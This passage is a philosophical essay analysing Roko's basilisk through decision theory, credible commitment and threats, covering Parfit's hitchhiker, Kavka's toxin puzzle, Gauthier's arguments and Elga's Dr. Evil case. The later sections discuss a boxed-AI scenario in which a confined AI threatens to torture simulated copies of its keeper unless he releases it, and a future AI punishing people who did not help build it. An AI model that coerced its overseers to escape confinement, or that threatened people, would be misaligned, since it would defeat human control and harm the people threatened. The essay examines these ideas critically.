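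Legal devices are better suited to promises than to threats. A borrower can sign a contract that lets the lender sue, which makes the promise to repay more credible. But, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes, a kidnapper could hardly get a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if nobody pays. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, might avoid this problem. Landis and Schwartzbach explain that the creator of such a program no longer controls it once it is deployed, and that it needs no court to enforce it.

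A superintelligence might be able to bind itself more directly by rewriting its own code to punish refusers even if that no longer served its other goals. Other agents would then need a way to check what it had done. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that even if they could inspect the new code, the AI might have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand that would let it escape the commitment. But Roko's AI has a more basic problem, because it would be making the change too late.

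### The timing problem

A binding device can deter someone only if it is in place, and they know about it, before they choose. Suppose a person decides in 2026 not to give money to an AI project, and the AI first runs in 2040. It could then rewrite its code or build a doomsday machine to guarantee a punishment, but neither could affect a decision made fourteen years earlier, so the AI would only be committing itself to a pointless punishment. It might have a reason to bind itself before dealing with other agents in 2041, but that would not be a reason to commit to punishing the person who refused in 2026.

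Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted". If it did so with a binding device, someone, most likely the AI's builders, would have had to install the device before the donors made their choice.

Builders could in principle make such a commitment. Economists have studied a similar arrangement between a company's owners and its managers. If the owners pay a manager for keeping the company in its market, regardless of profits, the manager will fight newcomers whom the owners would have tolerated. Builders could likewise announce that they were making an AI to punish everyone who had refused to contribute. This would be an ordinary threat by living people, with the AI as the device that commits them to carrying it out.

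The AI's builders would have to want it to punish people, and they would have strong reasons not to. If they announced a plan to torture people while asking for money, they would probably be reported to the police before they raised any. If they wanted a benevolent AI, making it punish people would defeat its purpose. They might also worry that the AI would decide they hadn't done enough themselves.

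Even builders who liked the idea would have trouble making the threat credible. Once they had collected the money and were about to finish the AI, including the punishment would harm people and waste some of the AI's resources without bringing in any more donations, so they would do better to leave it out. Potential donors could foresee this, so the builders would need a commitment of their own, such as a design they couldn't alter, before the donors decided. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes the same point about delegation in general: giving a delegate different incentives helps only if others already have reason to believe that those incentives will stay in place.

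Builders who wanted revenge for its own sake would not face this problem, because they would still want to include the punishment after the money had arrived. Their threat could be credible if people knew they wanted revenge and expected them to succeed. But people would then have good reason to stop them or support a competing project. The threat would also come from the builders' desire for revenge, not from the AI's own reasoning about the past.

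## Agents that choose a policy instead of single acts

An AI might punish people for past refusals even without a device that binds it to do so or a desire for revenge. It might reason that punishing refusers was the best policy to have, and that it should keep to the policy even when it gains nothing by doing so. In some situations, agents who reason this way do far better than agents who don't, though the reasoning sounds like a simple mistake.

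### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described one such situation in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. You are stranded in a desert without money when the only driver for miles stops. You promise to pay her once you reach town. She can't make you pay, but she is very good at judging people and will take you only if she foresees that you will pay.

Suppose the lift costs $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000, and the driver judges people correctly 99% of the time. Someone who would pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, which is an average loss of $10,990. Someone who would not pay loses $990,000 on average, because the driver leaves without them 99% of the time.

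In town, however, paying only costs you $1,000. A causal decision theorist keeps the money because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential decision theorist also keeps it, because they can already see the town and paying would tell them nothing new about the rescue. The driver foresees this and usually leaves either one in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the case favours functional decision theory, whose followers would pay and so get the lift.

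An *updateless* agent also pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before certain information arrived. Before the agent knew whether the driver would take it, a policy of paying looked much better, and the agent does not reconsider once it is safely in town.

A causal decision theorist who saw the driver coming would gladly sign a contract that forced her to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Newcomb's problem, where she would welcome the chance to commit to taking one box before the predictor made its prediction. They argue that a functional decision theorist needs no such contract. This is why policy-choosing agents pose a serious challenge to the "no gain" reply. Roko's AI could not bind itself before it existed, but if it reasoned this way from the start, it might behave as if it had.

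### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle with a similar structure, which Gauthier (1994) retells in *Assure and Threaten*. A wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is too shrewd to fool, and he doesn't care whether you actually drink the toxin.

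By morning the money is either in your account or it isn't, so drinking would only make you ill for a day. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational. But if you know at midnight that you will have no good reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to, and without the intention you don't get the money.

Gauthier thought you should drink the toxin. He asked you to imagine that someone could tie you to a couch for the night, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that would release the toxin at eight. Most people would accept this for a million dollars if it would convince the scholar. Deciding to drink would get you the same money without the night on the couch. It seemed to Gauthier "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

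### A threat worth 76

The same reasoning seems to justify carrying out a threat that has failed. The threatener in the two-move game gains 100 when a target complies and loses 20 when it punishes a refusal. Suppose 80% of targets comply if its policy is to punish refusals, and none comply if its policy is not to. Punishing then gains an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76 per target, while not punishing gains 0. Punishing is the better policy as long as more than one target in six complies.

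If a target refuses, carrying out the punishment lowers the threatener's payoff from 0 to −20, just as paying the driver makes you $1,000 poorer. Whether the threatener punishes depends on its decision theory and on how much it knows. The table assumes that the target can foresee the threatener's policy.

| When the threatener decides | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target chooses | Binds itself to punish, if it can | Binds itself to punish, if it can | Adopts the policy of punishing |
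| After the target chooses, before it learns the choice | Does not bind itself | Binds itself to punish, if it can | Keeps to the policy |
| After it learns that the target refused | Does nothing | Does nothing | Punishes |

In the middle row, a causal agent sees that it can't change the target's choice, so committing could only lose it 20. An evidential agent has a reason to commit, because if it does, the target probably foresaw this and complied. Once it knows the target has refused, committing can no longer be evidence that the target complied.

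Causal and evidential agents both recalculate when they learn of a refusal. The chance of compliance falls from 80% to zero, so the expected 80 disappears and only the 20 remains. An updateless agent also knows about the refusal, but still chooses according to the original calculation. Taking a loss to follow a policy that has visibly failed seems perverse, but it is much harder to call the hitchhiker a fool for paying, even though he also knows that he is already in town.

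### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Philosophers writing about nuclear weapons had already struggled with this conflict. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that would very likely prevent a nuclear attack if it sincerely intended to retaliate. Probably nothing else would work, because its enemy would be likely to discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

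Kavka argued that it could be right for the nation to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. We normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, but this one has what he called "autonomous effects", because it influences the enemy whether or not anyone ever retaliates. But a rational and morally good person couldn't form it. Such a person would know there were conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and so would be "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". To protect their country, they might have to corrupt themselves deliberately, perhaps through re-education that left them caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka concluded, with some discomfort, that this could be right.

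Roko's AI would have the same trouble, because it would apparently have to become less benevolent before it could sincerely intend to torture its own supporters. Kavka also thought that few real situations would fit his description, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. Donors who cannot inspect an AI cannot discover that it is bluffing.

### Gauthier's defence of failed threats

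Kavka was mainly concerned with morality, while David Gauthier asked whether it can be rational, given an agent's aims, to carry out a threat that has already failed. In a 1984 article he answered that it can. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gauthier's argument in steps. Intending to retaliate gives the agent the best prospects, so it is rational to intend it. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Retaliation must therefore be rational too, as long as the agent took into account that the threat might fail when it formed the intention.

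Gauthier argued that a rational agent should look for the best disposition rather than the best act on each occasion. If the best disposition is to retaliate, then acting on it is rational. This was his answer to the objection that retaliation does not become rational just because it would be useful if it were.

David Lewis argued in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out, because these are different acts done at different times. If deterrence fails, the right act may unfortunately cause the wrong one.

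The philosopher Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh discusses, argued against Gauthier from Gauthier's own principle. Before an attack, the best disposition is to retaliate, but afterwards it is best to be disposed not to retaliate. An agent that always acts on the best disposition should therefore switch after the attack and not retaliate. If it can foresee this, it can't sincerely intend to retaliate before the attack happens.

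Gauthier answered that the agent had already taken the risk of failure into account when it chose its disposition, so considering the failure again would be double counting. MacIntosh replied that the situation has changed, because the disposition might have prevented the attack beforehand but can only do harm afterwards. Updateless agents agree with Gauthier. The sum that gave 76 already included 4 for punishing the one target in five who refuses, so they see no reason to count it again when they meet that target.

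MacIntosh thought that Gauthier's argument failed but that retaliation could still be rational. He argued that if an agent would do better with different preferences, it may be rational to adopt them, so that the agent actually prefers to retaliate after an attack. An AI that did this would be making itself want revenge.

### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit objected to Gauthier that a disposition can be useful even if some of the acts it produces are irrational. His best-known example is "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", from *Reasons and Persons*, which he returns to in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). A robber tells a man to open his safe and threatens to start killing his children if he doesn't. Opening the safe may not save them, because the robber might kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. So the man swallows a drug that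 makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer affect him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber may as well leave.

Taking the drug is rational, but while its effects last, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts were rational too, since they helped to persuade the robber that threats were useless. So Parfit changed the story: the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy acts now achieve nothing, but Gauthier would still have to call them rational because they come from a useful disposition. Parfit found it very hard to believe that they were rational.

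Parfit was also unconvinced by Gauthier's claim that a deterrer should carry out her threat because the value of her policy had depended on her willingness to do so. "So what?" he wrote. He could not see why she should keep to the policy once it had failed.

An updateless agent need not defend burning the manuscripts. In the altered story, the robber leaves because of the drug and would do so whether or not the man burned anything, so a policy of burning them has no advantage. The driver in the desert, by contrast, decides by predicting whether the hitchhiker will pay. If he were not going to pay, she would probably have foreseen that and left him there. Parfit's example is therefore a strong objection to the view that any act is rational if it comes from a useful disposition, but a weaker objection to the view that an agent should choose the best policy.

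### Gauthier changes his mind

By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn his defence of carrying out failed threats, but he still thought it could be rational to keep a costly commitment. In his example, a farmer needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbour will help only if she expects him to help with hers the week after. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping her once his own harvest is in. If she is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, he can get her help only if he really will help her in return.

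Gauthier now proposed that an agent should keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves the agent better off than never having made it. The farmer passes this test because exchanging help is better for him than harvesting alone. The hitchhiker passes because he loses $1,000 instead of his life. Someone who drinks the toxin also passes, because they are ill for a day but have a million dollars.

A single threat normally fails the test. In the example, a threatener that punishes a refusal ends up with −20, when it would have had 0 without making the threat. Gauthier explained the difference between threats and assurances by when the agent has to make a sacrifice. The farmer has to do his part only if his assurance has worked, whereas a threatener has to carry out its threat only if the threat has failed. A threatener that is refused learns that making the threat was a mistake, but the farmer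 learns no such thing when his neighbour arrives in the field.

This is an appealing way to keep what is good about commitment and drop what is bad, but it can leave an agent worse off. In Gauthier's example, exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while working alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance would therefore be worth 6.4 to him on average. But if he turned out to be unlucky, he would have done better never to have given it, so under the new test he would break it. He can honestly offer to help only if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if they work separately. The conditional offer is worth only 8 to her on average, so she declines. He is left with 5, whereas an updateless farmer would have kept the unconditional assurance and got 6.4 on average.

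Gauthier then allowed some threats. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. It might lose money by retaliating on a particular occasion, but still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. With the earlier numbers, a threatener who makes ten threats gains 800 from the eight that succeed and loses 40 by punishing the two refusers. The threatener ends up with 760, compared with 0 without the policy, so punishing the refusers passes the test. Gauthier excluded threats he called apocalyptic, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed, because that loss would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

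Gauthier's revised view therefore only partly supports the "no gain" reply. If Roko's AI had threatened one person and failed, it should leave that person alone. But the threat is supposed to apply to every potential donor, and if enough of them had donated because of the AI's policy, the AI would pass Gauthier's test even after punishing the rest. Gauthier did suggest, however, that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people, who could adopt a policy of resisting them.

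Parfit had another objection to letting past gains justify a present loss. He imagined two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which has already saved his life once. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut, just as a rescue party lands on the beach. The second man has gained more from ignoring threats than he would lose by dying now, since he would otherwise have died long ago. Even so, Parfit thought it would plainly be irrational for him to die for a coconut when he could hand it over and go home.

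An AI might likewise do best to abandon its policy of punishing people once it had got everything it was going to get from them. But anyone who could foresee that would not have given in to the threat. Gauthier admitted that he could not remove this conflict, because an agent's expectations change over time and no account of rational choice can make its actions look best from every point in its life.

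### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended a similar kind of commitment in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and later carries it out because it is the plan, even if it would prefer another option when comparing them afresh. A *sophisticated* chooser, by contrast, predicts what it will want to do later and adopts only plans it will be willing to follow. A resolute hitchhiker keeps his promise to pay, but a sophisticated one can't honestly make that promise because he knows he wouldn't pay.

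His resolution gets him out of the desert only because the driver can foresee it. McClennen was suspicious of this kind of foresight, and *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) discusses his attack on the assumption that a rational player's opponent will already have foreseen whatever the player finally decides. McClennen thought this assumption would lead to disaster in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each could reason that if he drove straight on, the other would have foreseen it and swerved, so both would drive straight on and die.

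Gibbard defended the assumption by distinguishing two thoughts. A driver may reasonably think about the other driver, "If I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to", because he trusts them both to work out what is rational. It does not follow that if he *were* to drive straight on, the other driver would have expected it. The rational choice may be to swerve, in which case the other driver expects him to swerve and would be wrong if he drove straight on.

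He gives the example of a woman, careful at arithmetic, who has won two prizes of $58 and $67. To collect them, she must mark the correct total on a multiple-choice test. She can be confident that whatever total she reaches will be right. But that confidence would be an absurd reason to mark $130, because the prizes add up to $125 and she would get nothing.

A threatener could make the same mistake. An AI may be confident that people foresaw its decision, but this gives it a reason to punish refusers only if people would have foreseen the opposite had it been going to leave them alone. That could be true if people had read its code or run an accurate copy of it, but not if they had only worked out what they thought a rational AI would do, because they would then have expected the same thing whatever the AI decided.

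### When the policy makes no difference

Punishing refusers gains the full 76 per person only if nobody would comply without the threat. Suppose 78% of people would have helped anyway because they wanted the AI to exist, and the threat raises this to 80%. Leaving refusers alone is then worth 78 per person and punishing them is worth 76, so an updateless agent leaves them alone. With 80% complying under the threat, punishing is the better policy only if fewer than 76% would have complied without it.

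The right baseline is what people would have done if the AI were really going to leave refusers alone, which may differ from what they would have done without hearing of the threat. Suppose a rumour about a vengeful AI frightens 80% of people into helping, none of whom would have helped otherwise. If the rumour would have been just as frightening whatever the AI was going to do, leaving refusers alone is worth 80 per person and punishing them is worth 76. An updateless AI would therefore leave them alone, as a causal one would.

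## What the threatened person would have to know about the AI

A short formula shows how much the AI's real policy would have to affect people's behaviour for punishing refusers to be worthwhile.

Let B be what the AI gains when one person complies, and c what it loses by punishing one person who refuses. Let p₁ be the chance that a person complies if the AI really would punish, and p₀ the chance if it really would not. A policy of punishing is worth p₁B − (1 − p₁)c per person on average. A policy of leaving refusers alone is worth p₀B. Punishing is therefore the better policy only if

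(p₁ − p₀) × B > (1 − p₁) × c

The left side is the value of the extra compliance, and the right side is the AI's average loss from punishing the people who refuse anyway. Suppose B is 100, and 10% of people would help an AI that wouldn't punish refusers.

| Cost of punishing one person | Compliance must rise from 10% to more than | Rise needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 15 |
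| 1 | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 10.0009% | 0.0009 |

Someone too frightened to refuse under either policy adds equally to p₁ and p₀, so their fear doesn't help justify punishing anyone. The same is true of someone who would refuse under either policy. If everyone belongs to one of these two groups, p₁ equals p₀, and the AI loses c for every refuser it punishes and gains nothing.

### The target's break-even probability

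The target of a threat has to judge how likely punishment is if they resist. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, first given as a lecture in 1959, analysed this as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. He observed that threats have a "built-in implausibility", so the threatener has to convince the victim that punishment is likely enough to make complying the better choice.

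Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* retells an example Ellsberg took from a newspaper. In December 1958, a "little old lady" pushed a note through a bank teller's window in New York. She wrote that she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank, and that unless he filled a bag with money, she would throw the acid in his face and somebody would get shot. The teller, who could see a glass of colourless liquid and about ninety customers, gave her $3,420.

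In Casselman's example, the victim loses 20 if he complies, 100 if he resists and is punished, and nothing if he resists and isn't punished. If the chance of punishment is q, resisting loses him 100q on average, so he should comply when q is above 20 ÷ 100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The 15% threshold in the earlier two-move game comes from the same calculation, 30 ÷ 200.

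The teller had to estimate q from the note and the glass, which would have looked the same if the woman had come alone with only water in the glass. She could therefore raise his estimate far above one in five without being willing to hurt him, and his fear gave her no reason to bring real acid.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are feasible, gives an example in which a threatener has a button that would destroy the target's $10,000 but cost her $500 to press. She demands $1,000. The target should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press it. If nobody would pay a threatener who was going to back down, being willing to press the button benefits her only if more than a third of her targets pay, since she gains $1,000 from each who pays and loses $500 on each who refuses. If targets would pay a bluffer just as often, being willing to press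 it never benefits her.

Roko's argument involves an extreme punishment, which lowers the target's break-even probability. If the punishment were worth −2,000,000 to the target instead of −200, complying would be the better choice whenever the chance of punishment was above 0.0015%. This makes the threat more frightening, but it can also make the AI's real policy matter less. Suppose the target initially thinks punishment is as likely as not. The AI's policy would affect what they do only if they would refuse when the AI was going to be merciful, and for that they would need evidence of mercy strong enough to bring their estimate below 0.0015%. Such evidence would have to be about 67,000 times as likely to appear if the AI were merciful as if it were not. With the milder punishment, evidence about six times as likely would be enough.

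By contrast, a sceptic whose estimate is already just under 0.0015% might comply after seeing slight evidence that the AI would punish. The AI's policy could therefore matter to them if they had a way to detect it.

### Why the AI would rather bluff

Yudkowsky's 2014 comment focused on this difficulty. He compared the basilisk to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish player would most like to betray a partner who cooperates because they believe the cooperation is mutual. For a blackmailing AI, the equivalent of betrayal is to hurt nobody. To rule this out, the target would have to know the AI very well.

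Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might have such knowledge of each other, and might cooperate with confidence if both badly wanted to. He thought no human, himself included, knew enough to become a target of genuine acausal blackmail, even if they deliberately tried. It would also be strange to try, because a person who could tell a real threat from a bluff would give the AI a reason to make a real one. His angry reply to Roko in 2010 relied on the same idea. He argued that only people who thought about such an AI in enough detail could give it a motive to follow through, so people should avoid thinking about it in that much detail.

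Unlike Alice, a donor in 2010 or 2026 would have no code to read. They would have to work out what the AI would value, how it would make decisions, and whether it would treat their reasoning as a prediction of the AI's own reasoning. They would also have to reach a different answer if the AI was going to be merciful. The AI would later need some way to know that the donor had done all this, because it can base its policy only on its own estimates of p₁ and p₀.

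*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that threateners want to appear committed whether or not they intend to follow through, so a target should be moved only by evidence that a bluffer would find hard to produce. An ordinary threatener can sometimes provide such evidence by carrying out part of the threat. That doesn't work if nobody can carry out the threat until long after the conflict is over, and Roko's AI can't send its targets any signal before they choose.

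The AI might be much better at predicting people than they are at predicting it. According to an argument reported in the essay, this gap favours the people, because they can commit to something and be sure that the AI will see it, whereas the AI can't show them its own commitments. The essay leaves open whether better prediction on both sides would favour the threatener or the target. The answer depends partly on whether targets can adopt a policy of refusing to give in.

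### Could a rough guess be enough?

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that the target may not need detailed knowledge if the AI loses little by punishing. Suppose people comply when they conclude that the AI would punish them for refusing, refuse when they conclude that it would not, and are right equally often whether or not it would. If the AI loses 20 by punishing and B is 100, people have to be right more than 54.5% of the time for the AI to gain from a policy of punishing. If it loses 1, they have to be right more than 50.25% of the time, and if it loses 0.001, more than 50.00025%.

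These figures suggest that requiring deep knowledge is too strict. With a cost of 0.001 and the 10% baseline in the table, the AI would only have to persuade about nine more people per million. A superintelligence might think it likely that at least that many had somehow sensed what it would do.

But the person's guess has to be right both when the AI would punish and when it would not. Someone who believes that every superintelligence would punish is right only about those that would, and complies either way, so p₁ and p₀ are equal. They remain equal even if a million people hold the same fixed belief.

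Crude predictions can be reliable. A weak chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves, but can be fairly sure from the rules of chess that it would give up a pawn rather than its queen. Similarly, people on both sides of this dispute accept that a superintelligence will tend to do what serves its goals. They disagree about whether punishing would serve its goals, and each side would hold the same view whatever the AI was going to decide.

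The AI's behaviour and people's fears might still be correlated, because both could have a common cause. Suppose vindictive people run some AI projects and kind people run others. The vindictive projects frighten 30% of people into helping, while 10% help the kind ones, and only the vindictive projects produce AIs that punish. Compliance is then 20 points higher for AIs that punish, which looks like enough to justify punishing even if the AI loses 20 by doing it.

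If an AI from a vindictive project left refusers alone, however, its builders would still have been vindictive and would still have frightened 30% of people. For this AI, p₁ and p₀ are both 30%, so it loses 0.7 × 20 = 14 per person by punishing. As in the smoking lesion case, a common cause explains the correlation, so a logical decision theorist ignores it. An evidential decision theorist might count it beforehand, but by the time the AI exists, it can see who helped.

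Accurate prediction could also work against the AI. Some people who correctly foresaw that an AI would torture them might help it, but others would try to stop anybody from building it, as Roko wanted. If the second group had more influence, p₁ would be lower than p₀, and a policy of punishment would leave the AI worse off even if punishing required no resources. When the case for punishing depends on nine people in a million, a few determined opponents are enough to reverse it.

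Because the AI in Roko's post is benevolent, it would be more averse to punishing people than these thresholds assume, but it also has a lot to gain. If 150,000 people die each day before it arrives, a donation that makes it arrive one second sooner saves nearly two lives, so B is not negligible even for a modest donor. The weak term in the formula is still p₁ − p₀, because if it is zero, the product is zero however large B is.

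### Threatening many people at once

Threatening millions of people instead of one doesn't by itself make punishment worthwhile for an AI. With N similar targets, the AI gains N × (p₁ − p₀) × B from the extra compliance and loses N × (1 − p₁) × c by carrying out the punishments, so N doesn't affect which is larger. A policy that loses 14 per person loses 14 million on a million people. Having more targets does help to make up for effort that stays the same however many people are threatened, such as searching old records to find out who knew about the AI and did nothing.

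*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* suggests that the extortionist with twenty targets might even hope for one of them to resist, since punishing that one would persuade the other nineteen to comply. Roko's AI can't benefit this way, because all its targets choose before it can punish anyone.

An AI with many potential targets could instead be selective. It might ignore people who had only heard a rumour of the threat and punish refusers who had understood it unusually well, because p₁ − p₀ would be larger in that group. This possibility is more serious, and it preserves the disturbing feature of Roko's original argument, that understanding the threat puts a person in danger. But the threat would apply to fewer people. A reader who has followed the argument knows only that such an AI is conceivable. To be in the group, they would also have to be able to tell an AI that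 would punish from one that wouldn't, and act differently as a result.

### AIs that want opposite things

Even a person who was sure that some future AI would punish people might not know what it wanted. A reply to the forum question *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish exactly what others reward. There are likewise many possible AIs, and one might punish people for having helped another with opposed goals.

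This objection works even if the two dangers do not cancel exactly. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI will punish them for refusing to help, and a 10% chance that a different AI will punish them for helping. Helping lowers their chance of punishment by 10 points. If punishment is worth −200 and helping is worth −30, that reduction is worth only 20, which is less than the 30 they lose by helping, so they should refuse. Helping would be the better choice only if the difference between the two chances were above 15 points, the same break-even figure as before.

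A defender of the basilisk can reply that Roko's version is more likely than its opposite, because it is much better known and because AIs with very different goals might all want to exist sooner. If the punishment is worth −2,000,000, the two probabilities only have to differ by just over 0.0015 points to justify helping. The objection is therefore weakest against the worst threats, where it works only if the probabilities are almost equal. But the person's decision then depends on a tiny difference between two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate, and the opposite version could easily be the more likely one.

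Rival threats also cause trouble for the AIs making them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same person and each tries to outdo the others with a worse threat. The victim can't satisfy them all, so giving in to one requires the same sacrifice as before but protects them less. The essay tentatively concludes that such auctions don't work well for the extortionists. Each rival lowers p₁ in the formula, because even people who correctly foresee that one AI would punish them may decide that obeying it isn't worthwhile.

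### Might you be a simulated copy?

In a stronger version of Roko's idea about punishing simulations, the AI threatens people who may already be simulations. LessWrong users have argued at length over a puzzle in which an AI is confined to a computer and can communicate with its keeper, Dave, only through a text terminal. The AI tells Dave that unless he releases it, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will relive his last five minutes exactly as he experienced them, and that it will torture only those who refuse to let it out. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

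If the copies exist and Dave could equally well be any of them, he is almost certainly a copy. Even if he cares only about himself, he then has reason to be afraid, because he is probably the one facing torture.

Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that reasoning of this kind is sound. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message and having the same experiences. It will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender.

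He supports the even split with the case of a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When Al wakes, he doesn't know whether he is Al or the duplicate, or how the coin landed. The duplication doesn't depend on the coin, so if he learned that he was Al, he should still give heads a 10% chance. "Al and tails" is therefore nine times as likely as "Al and heads".

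Suppose the researchers let only one of the two men wake, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga argues that the man who wakes has learned nothing about the coin, since he already knew that somebody would wake up feeling just like this. He should still give heads a 10% chance, which makes "duplicate and tails" nine times as likely as "Al and heads". Both tails possibilities are nine times as likely as "Al and heads", so they are equally likely. The two heads possibilities are also equally likely.

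In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson rejects the claim that the man who wakes should keep his 10%. He distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we don't. A spin of a fair roulette wheel is risky, while a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain. In his example, Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows nothing about horses, but she gives each number on the die a one in six chance. Then she hears Mack celebrating, and learns that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won. Her view of the die should now be as uncertain as her view of the horses. Al is in a similar position when he wakes, because he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

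Weatherson accepts that Dr. Evil should treat the two possibilities alike, but not that he must give each exactly 50%. Dr. Evil could instead give both a range, such as 20% to 80%, or even 0% to 100%. How much this helps him depends on his break-even probability. If surrendering is worth −30 and torture −200, he should surrender when his chance of being the duplicate is above 15%. The first range is entirely above 15%, so he should still surrender. The second extends both above and below 15%, so it doesn't settle whether he should surrender.

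Elga's principle applies only to people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable, and in his example, Dr. Evil is certain that his duplicate exists. Elga calls it absurd to think that you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person merely because both would feel the same. So someone who imagines that a future AI might simulate them can't conclude that they have an even chance of being a simulation.

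*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* addresses this gap by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the world is as it appears, and the second is that somebody has filled the universe with simulated people who are wondering about the basilisk. If one person in ten thousand wonders about it in an ordinary world, and nearly everyone does in the simulated one, then wondering about it is about 10,000 times as likely under the second hypothesis. How probable that makes the second hypothesis depends on how probable it was before this evidence. If it began with a chance of one in a billion, it ends up at about one in 100,000.

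The questioner concedes that the same argument would favour any hypothesis in which most observers share your thoughts, and might lead to solipsism. The questioner later draws on a different way of counting, from a post by Stuart Armstrong. On this count, each hypothesis contains exactly one person who is you, so the number of other people with similar thoughts is not evidence for either hypothesis. Philosophers disagree about how to count in such cases.

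### Does the AI have any reason to hurt the copies?

Even if Elga is right and Dave should be terrified, the boxed AI still needs a reason to torture anyone. If Dave lets it out, it has what it wanted, and if he refuses and reaches for the power switch, torturing his copies won't open the box. Running the copies might have helped the AI find out which words would persuade him, but torturing them afterwards wouldn't help. Dave can't see into the machine, so he would be just as frightened if it had created no copies.

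The copies can't supply the missing knowledge either. To make Dave doubt whether he is the original or a copy, the AI must give each copy the same experiences as the original until after the decision. Any evidence that revealed the AI's real policy to a copy but not to Dave would also show the copy that it was a copy. So the copies know no more about the AI than Dave does. Dave would need to know a great deal about the AI, and the AI's ability to simulate him perfectly doesn't give him that knowledge.

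Elga avoids this problem by stipulating that the Philosophy Defense Force never sends false messages. A threat from someone who never lies is a commitment, since backing down would make the message false. In one variant of the boxed-AI puzzle, Dave also knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Such an AI might really torture the copies, and Dave would have good reason to expect it to. But Roko's AI has made no statement to anyone, so it could leave everyone alone without having lied.

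Even if the threateners are honest, their target can use the same argument against them. Elga admits that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences and facing torture if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of its own, and he could respond with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". The race resembles the problem of AIs with opposite demands, except that each side can improve its odds by making more copies.

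An AI could have a reason to punish people if it feared that it was itself a simulation. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* raises the possibility that somebody who creates simulated people and punishes those who refuse to comply might do so to avoid punishment by their own creator. One reply is that an AI with this worry would try to please its own possible creator, who probably wouldn't care what the AI did to people who were long dead. The AI would punish them only if it thought its creator demanded it. The creator would then need a reason to carry out the threat against the AI, and the AI would have to know enough about its creator to tell a real threat from a bluff.

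## How programs that can read or simulate each other make commitments credible

The donors in Roko's post could not tell a real threat from a bluff, because they had no code to read. When two computer programs can inspect each other, each program's code can serve as a commitment, because it determines what that program will do in every situation. Anyone who understands the code knows what the commitment is.

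Game theorists study this by having each player in an ordinary game write and submit a program that chooses an action for them. Each program receives the other's code before choosing, and the players cannot intervene after submitting.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

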